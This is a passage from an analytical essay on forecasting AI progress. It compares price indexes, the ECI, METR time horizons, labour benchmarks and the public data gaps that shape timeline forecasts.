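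The same revenue trend therefore gives dates more than two years apart depending on the price assumed, and the accounts don't show which price to use. Price cuts also hide growth in use. If customers buy twice as much AI work at a 40% lower price, revenue rises by only 20%. I think competition is another confounder, since a rival's cheaper model can reduce a company's revenue without making its AI any less capable.

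### The price of AI work

A price index for AI has to separate cheaper AI from better AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, using posted prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. One follows each model's own price from month to month and shows a fall of only 7% a year. This method misses most of the change because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

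The other way, a hedonic index, estimates how much buyers normally pay for extra quality and adjusts for it. Suppose a model one unit more capable usually costs twice as much. If a new model is one unit better than the old one and costs the same, the quality-adjusted price has halved. Using this method, Zhu's main estimate is that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

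The quality measure is a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores, much like the ECI, so any weaknesses in the scale also affect the price index. Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had trained on the questions. Removing these six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998). But it reduced the estimated annual price fall from 59% to 32% under one treatment of measurement error, because the price index also depends on the distances between models.

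Customers care more about the price of a finished task. If the price per token halves but a reasoning model writes four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Zhu's three per-task series don't even agree on the direction:

| Period | Change in price per task, annual rate |
|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% |

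All three intervals include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result from an earlier version. The series cover different periods and use different estimation windows. They also use token counts measured only once, in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months, so the data can't show whether the same models had become more or less wordy.

Zhu cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, so the two results don't contradict each other. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Epoch AI's estimate is more relevant to forecasting when AI will be cheap enough for a particular job, provided that the benchmark resembles the job.

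Even the per-token trend is hard to extrapolate. Half of the total fall came in two months with important new releases, and the main index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns that the rate describes only the months it covers and can't be used to forecast later ones.

### Between ability and effect

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly because adoption and GDP figures lag behind what AI systems can do. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. If firms take two years to put a new ability to use, and time horizons double every four months, today's economic data reflect systems with time horizons 1/64 as long as those of the best current models.

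Adoption also varies widely among people with access to the same models. In 2025, Anthropic found that use of Claude per working-age person was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore and 0.27 times in India, and that use rose strongly with national income. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes polling which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Someone has to redesign the job before the saving on that part makes the product cheaper.

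Regulation can end a model's economic use without changing its capability. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had tested Fable 5 on only 218 of the Remote Labor Index projects when the US government restricted access to it. The restriction also stopped customers from using the model.

Lowering the cost of work can also increase the amount people do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Those projects may be more ambitious or just need more labour, so the figures don't show that AI raised total demand. Still, they illustrate why a forecaster can't predict how many hours people will work by subtracting the hours AI saves on a task.

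These delays probably vary, so a forecaster can't correct for them by shifting the whole curve by two years. Suppose AI stopped improving today and firms applied it to 10% of suitable work this year, 20% next year and 40% the year after. Its economic effect would quadruple in two years with no change in ability, and a forecaster who took that growth as a sign of better models would wrongly predict further progress.

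## Where the measures agree and where they diverge

The measures nearly always agree about direction. Models with higher ECI scores tend to have longer time horizons, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked how close the relationship is. The researchers fitted a straight line from capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest to check the result. The fit was good (R² = 0.85):

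horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on the paper's original scale. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives a horizon of e^5.20, or about 181. The unit must be minutes, because 181 hours would be longer than a working month.

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | About 1 hour |
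| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 17 minutes (old suite), 3 hours 34 minutes (new suite) |

Combining benchmarks improves predictions of horizons. GPQA Diamond alone predicts them with an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data is 0.62. FrontierMath reaches 0.97, but only about ten models have both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon, so the figure could easily be luck.

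Later models are a harder test of the formula. On today's ECI, it implies that horizons double about every 4.5 points. It predicts horizons of about 36 hours for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which score 166, and METR reportedly found that the best models of that period could do tasks that take about a working week. The formula does worse on Claude Opus 4.6, predicting 6.5 hours when METR measured 12. That error of nearly one doubling is modest on a scale that covers more than 14 doublings, but it could still shift a forecast by several months.

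The formula also shows that the straight line in the ECI chart and the exponential curve in METR's chart are nearly the same trend on different vertical axes. Since September 2024 the record ECI has risen by 14 points a year. At 4.5 points per doubling, that is one doubling every 3.8 months, close to what METR finds.

Some of this agreement arises because both numbers rise over time. Release dates alone would predict horizons fairly well. Models with the same ECI score can also have different horizons. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but METR gives them horizons of 3 hours 34 minutes and 4 hours 53 minutes.

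The size of the gap between two models can also depend on which METR figure is used. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists values from METR's data file as of October. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours, about twice the 5.9 hours of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons are almost equal, at 70 and 66 minutes.

Converting scores to hours can also cause confusion. *Rosetta Stone* forecast a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028, which the formula converts to 1,900 hours, nearly a working year. But the paper gives 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That figure matches the formula only if a week means 168 hours and the capability is slightly higher, about 4.5. Anyone who assumes 40-hour weeks will read it as 680 hours, about a third of the 1,900.

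### Whether the vertical axes mean anything

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) accepts that the two charts show essentially the same thing, but argues that neither has a meaningful vertical axis. If he is right, both scales are only ordinal, so the charts can't show whether capability itself is growing steadily or exponentially.

Lewis's case against the ECI starts with the link function, the assumed curve that sets the distances between models. The choice of curve matters little for the broad trend. *Rosetta Stone* also tested a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). Lewis calls this problem relatively minor. He found that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much the same.

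Lewis puts more weight on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If a set of capabilities C fits all the scores, we can replace each C with e^C and bend every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores stay exactly the same, but capability that used to rise in a straight line now rises exponentially. Only the assumption about shape can determine which version is right, and Lewis sees no reason why very different tests should share one shape.

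The logic is correct, so the ECI is not proof that capability grows linearly. But this hardly affects a forecast of when a model will reach some score, because the date is the same on both versions, just as it is with hours and log-hours. The assumption is also useful, since it lets forecasters predict a model's scores on dozens of tests from one number.

Lewis also argues that even a perfect scale would measure the wrong thing. Chess ratings work because being good at chess is almost the same as winning games. If one model beats another on 99.9% of coding problems, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't a thousand times better at programming. Defenders of the ECI can reply that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, which suggests that the tests all measure something broader than skill at any one of them. Lewis grants this, and it supports using the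 index to rank models, but a correlation can't show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability.

### Hours and the logarithm of hours

Lewis's objection to the time horizon starts from METR's data, in which the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost in a straight line with the share of tasks it solves. Each extra 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon. A chart of raw scores therefore looks much like METR's usual logarithmic chart, and the exponential curve appears only when the horizon is plotted in hours on a linear axis.

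The 6 points follow largely from METR's choice of tasks. The suite's tasks take from about 2 seconds to about 30 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings. If they are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon brings about 6.4% of the suite within reach. If METR had instead spread them evenly over hours, with as many tasks between 20 and 21 hours as in the first hour, raw scores would have stayed near zero for years and then risen sharply. The near-straight line therefore reflects how the tasks are distributed, and isn't by itself evidence against the horizon. METR's finding that models pass short tasks more often than long ones doesn't follow from the choice of tasks.

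Lewis also suggests that hours may grow so fast because the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty for them. A mathematician answers a multiplication question instantly, while a child has to work it out. Someone without the training might need weeks to answer a question from the mathematician's own exams. In METR's comparison, maintainers finished issues in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did, but few people would call them 5 to 18 times as able. If he's right, exponential growth in hours could come from steady growth in ability.

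The best argument for measuring tasks in hours is that employers pay for hours. An eight-hour task usually costs about eight times as much in labour as a one-hour task, however hard it is. Hours therefore seem right for forecasting cost, but the logarithm of hours is more plausible for claims about ability. Even the logarithm can't be an exact measure of difficulty, because 30-minute tasks are only a little harder for AI than 2-minute ones.

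Lewis gives an example of what would follow if capability were proportional to the length of a model's time horizon. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so ten weeks of work at Anthropic would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Similar jumps would occur with any measure that doubles at a steady pace, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

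The same problem affects older comparisons. In an analysis that went back to 2019, *Rosetta Stone* gave an early version of GPT-3 a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61:

| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 times |
| Horizon in doublings | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 times |
| Horizon in minutes | 3.9 | 210 | 55 times |

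All three scales agree that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one before it, though we can't tell from any of them how much larger. Many people nevertheless found it less impressive. *Rosetta Stone* suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the step feel smaller, or that the scores of the earliest models are unreliable because few benchmarks cover them. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the intervals never meant much. Any of these explanations could be true.

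The example succeeds against anyone who treats hours as units of capability. METR doesn't, and a forecast based on doubling times doesn't have to.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

*Rosetta Stone* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024. METR's original study shows a similar acceleration that year, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four, making progress 1.75 times as fast. The two measures are built from different data and seem to confirm each other.

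Lewis thinks both may share a flaw. Around the time the first reasoning models appeared, test builders released many new benchmarks of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks in the ECI have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. The index may also have shifted towards what reasoning models do best.

METR's suite has a similar boundary between SWAA's single-step tasks and HCAST's longer ones. Lewis observes that the share of tasks solved starts to rise faster at about 25%, roughly the point where models have solved all the SWAA tasks. Small gains in accuracy per step produce larger gains on longer tasks, as they did on the ten-step questions.

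His argument is stronger against METR's chart than against the ECI. The ECI estimates a discrimination for each benchmark, so more discriminating benchmarks shouldn't create a false acceleration if the rest of the model is right. METR's formula gives each AI system one slope across the whole suite, so it can't account for a difference between SWAA and HCAST. A tilt towards reasoning could still affect both measures.

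Epoch AI found an acceleration on the ECI, on METR's horizons and on a separate maths index, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models after an initial jump. To check whether more frequent releases had created the effect, it also filled in daily values between record-setting models and got broadly the same result. But all three measures concentrate on maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

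A fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis reads the result as support for his view, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination and so doesn't join old tests to new ones. The data fit both explanations.

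*Rosetta Stone* offers some evidence on a related worry, that developers' favourite benchmarks inflate the scores. It compares 9 benchmarks that large developers had reported results on with 10 that they hadn't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two months of progress at the faster rate and could be due to chance. This doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation, because both groups of benchmarks date from 2024 or later and could lean towards reasoning.

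Progress on maths and code very probably sped up, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain. A better test would score each new model only on benchmarks that predate it and measure how much of the acceleration remains.

### Gaps in the public record

Forecasters want to know how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 to check whether public data can support that calculation.

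| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

A line relating compute to horizons would therefore be based on seven closed models. It would also leave out the models that matter most, because none of the closed models released in 2026 has a compute estimate. More data of the same kind won't fix this while developers withhold their compute figures and METR's horizons cover only closed models.

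The results also come from few sources. Of 71 quantitative records, 52 (73%) are from METR. Costa calculates from each source's share that the records are about as varied as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size. The 73% probably overstates the dependence on METR. METR publishes a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems, which accounts for its 52 records, and each pair comes from one curve. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%. Still, a mistake in METR's methods would affect most of the evidence.

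Costa also compared the two versions of METR's suite, using seven models with results on both. A line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons had a slope of 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. The slope would be 1 if the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount, so a forecaster can't join the two series by multiplying one by a constant.

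Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 31 models. He also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, on six models. The slope was 0.98 on the logistic scale, which looks like a simple shift, but 1.31 with raw percentages. So whether two tests appear to differ by a simple shift can depend on the scale as much as on the tests.

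Costa is the only author of this preprint, and his percentages describe a sample he chose partly for the compute analysis, not all AI systems. He lists four known omissions. His slope estimates also ignore errors in the old scores. The gap between compute and horizons is his most secure finding because it follows from who publishes what. The 73% figure would change with a different selection of records.

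### The same fifteen months on every measure

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, which makes it a convenient starting point. The measures describe the period since then very differently:

| Measure | Starting point | Latest figure | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | GPT-5, probably below GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed for leading models | Unknown |
| ECI | 150 (GPT-5) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | About 21 months' worth in 15 months |
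| 50% time horizon | 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | 11 times as long |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 90.4% | Nearly solved |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% | Saturated |
| GDPval, wins plus ties | 47.6% (at launch) | 74% (February 2026) | Ahead of professionals, by this count |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (at launch) | 15.8% | Six times as many projects, but most still fail |
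| Research speed at Anthropic | – | No sustained doubling | Smaller than any of the test results suggest |

Every row with two figures shows improvement, so the table doesn't support a claim that AI has stalled, but the size of the improvement varies. Scores rose most on the benchmarks where models moved through the steep middle of an S-shaped curve during these months. The Remote Labor Index either started lower on its curve or tests something that improves more slowly, and the scores alone don't show which.

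The table also combines the effects of better models and changed tests, since METR's suite, FrontierMath, the ECI's method and the budgets on the Remote Labor Index all changed over the period it covers.

A model can look ordinary on one measure when another gives only a lower bound for it. Benjamin Todd notes that outsiders believed Anthropic's Mythos was on trend on the ECI before Epoch AI had published an official score. METR could say only that an early version's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Someone following only METR's chart might have suspected a leap that the ECI chart didn't show.

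### How forecasts have moved

Changing a measure can change a forecast even when no new model appears. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The trend became steeper because time-horizon estimates fell for older models, such as two versions of GPT-4 (by 35% and 57%), and rose for recent ones, such as GPT-5 (by 55%) and Opus 4.5 (by 11%).

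Suppose a forecaster starts from GPT-5 and wants to know when horizons will reach a working month of 167 hours. On the old suite, that takes 6.2 doublings of 165 days each, which gives May 2028. On the new suite, it takes 5.5 doublings of 131 days each, which gives August 2027. Changing the suite makes the forecast almost ten months earlier, although the models are the same.

A well-known forecast shifted in a similar way. The AI Futures Project predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the project had published its model. The first reason the update lists is the switch to METR's new version. The switch wasn't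 the only reason for the roughly 18-month shift, but the example above shows that it could plausibly explain a large part.

The next update, in August, was much smaller and made AI Futures Project's dates only slightly earlier. AI Futures Project describes its original model as using METR's coding horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, but it has since broadened its evidence to include revenue and coding uplift. The small change is mildly reassuring, because a forecast that depended entirely on METR's scale might have moved more, though several changes could also have cancelled out.

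The same version change affected other forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* compared growth of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024, and part of that difference came from the new suite. It took the faster rate as a sign of short timelines, with a median of three years to AGI.

Panels of people have predicted specific scores less accurately than simple trend lines have. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13%, and the best model got 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%.

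The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in a tournament it ran in 2022. Participants, including AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), predicted scores on three benchmarks and when an AI would first achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave what happened a probability of only 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% probability, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

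Percentages can exaggerate such errors. The miss on MATH was 1.9 units on the logistic scale. A forecaster who made an equally large error near the top of the scale might predict 95% and see 99%, which would look nearly perfect. This explains why some misses look so bad, but not why nearly all of them fell on the same side.

*Rosetta Stone*'s trend line did better than the panels when tested from September 2024, predicting only slightly less progress than occurred over the next year. The comparison somewhat favors the trend line, because *Rosetta Stone* ran the test after the fact, while the panels had to commit to their forecasts in advance and answered harder questions, including one about a single event. Still, forecasters who distrusted the steep trend and were as cautious as the panels would have been less accurate.

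### What forecasters could use

An index seems the best choice for comparing models and spotting a change in the pace of progress, but it can't identify the score at which AI would become transformative. Some people still think one good index is enough. A reader's comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the ECI measures general capability better than the time horizon does because it draws on more data, from more varied sources. The ECI's main drawback is that outsiders can't interpret its numbers. Epoch AI now converts each ECI value into expected scores on individual benchmarks, which helps anyone who knows those benchmarks.

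The threshold is easier to state in a unit such as hours. Such a unit also suits questions about labour, provided that the tasks resemble the job and someone can time people doing them. METR's horizons meet the timing condition less well as tasks grow to a week or more, which is also when forecasters come to depend on them.

Costa instead recommends a portfolio of measures. He identifies 16 kinds, from algorithmic efficiency and reliability to field experiments, and argues against averaging them into one score. Several of his proposals would be useful whichever measure people prefer. For example, testers could keep a panel of open-weight models and run all of them on each new version of a test. Since the models wouldn't change, any shift in their scores must come from the test. However, a portfolio doesn't produce a date, and when its measures disagree, as they do in the table above, someone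 still has to decide which ones matter for the question.

Lewis would rather drop general capability from most arguments and forecast specific things. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity could track the number of attacks, the price of insurance against them and reported vulnerabilities. Like the Olympiad question, these forecasts can be clearly right or wrong without any theory of intelligence. But forecasters can't extrapolate a trend for a rare event until it has happened a few times, so those who want early warning of the first one still need a measure of what AI systems can do.
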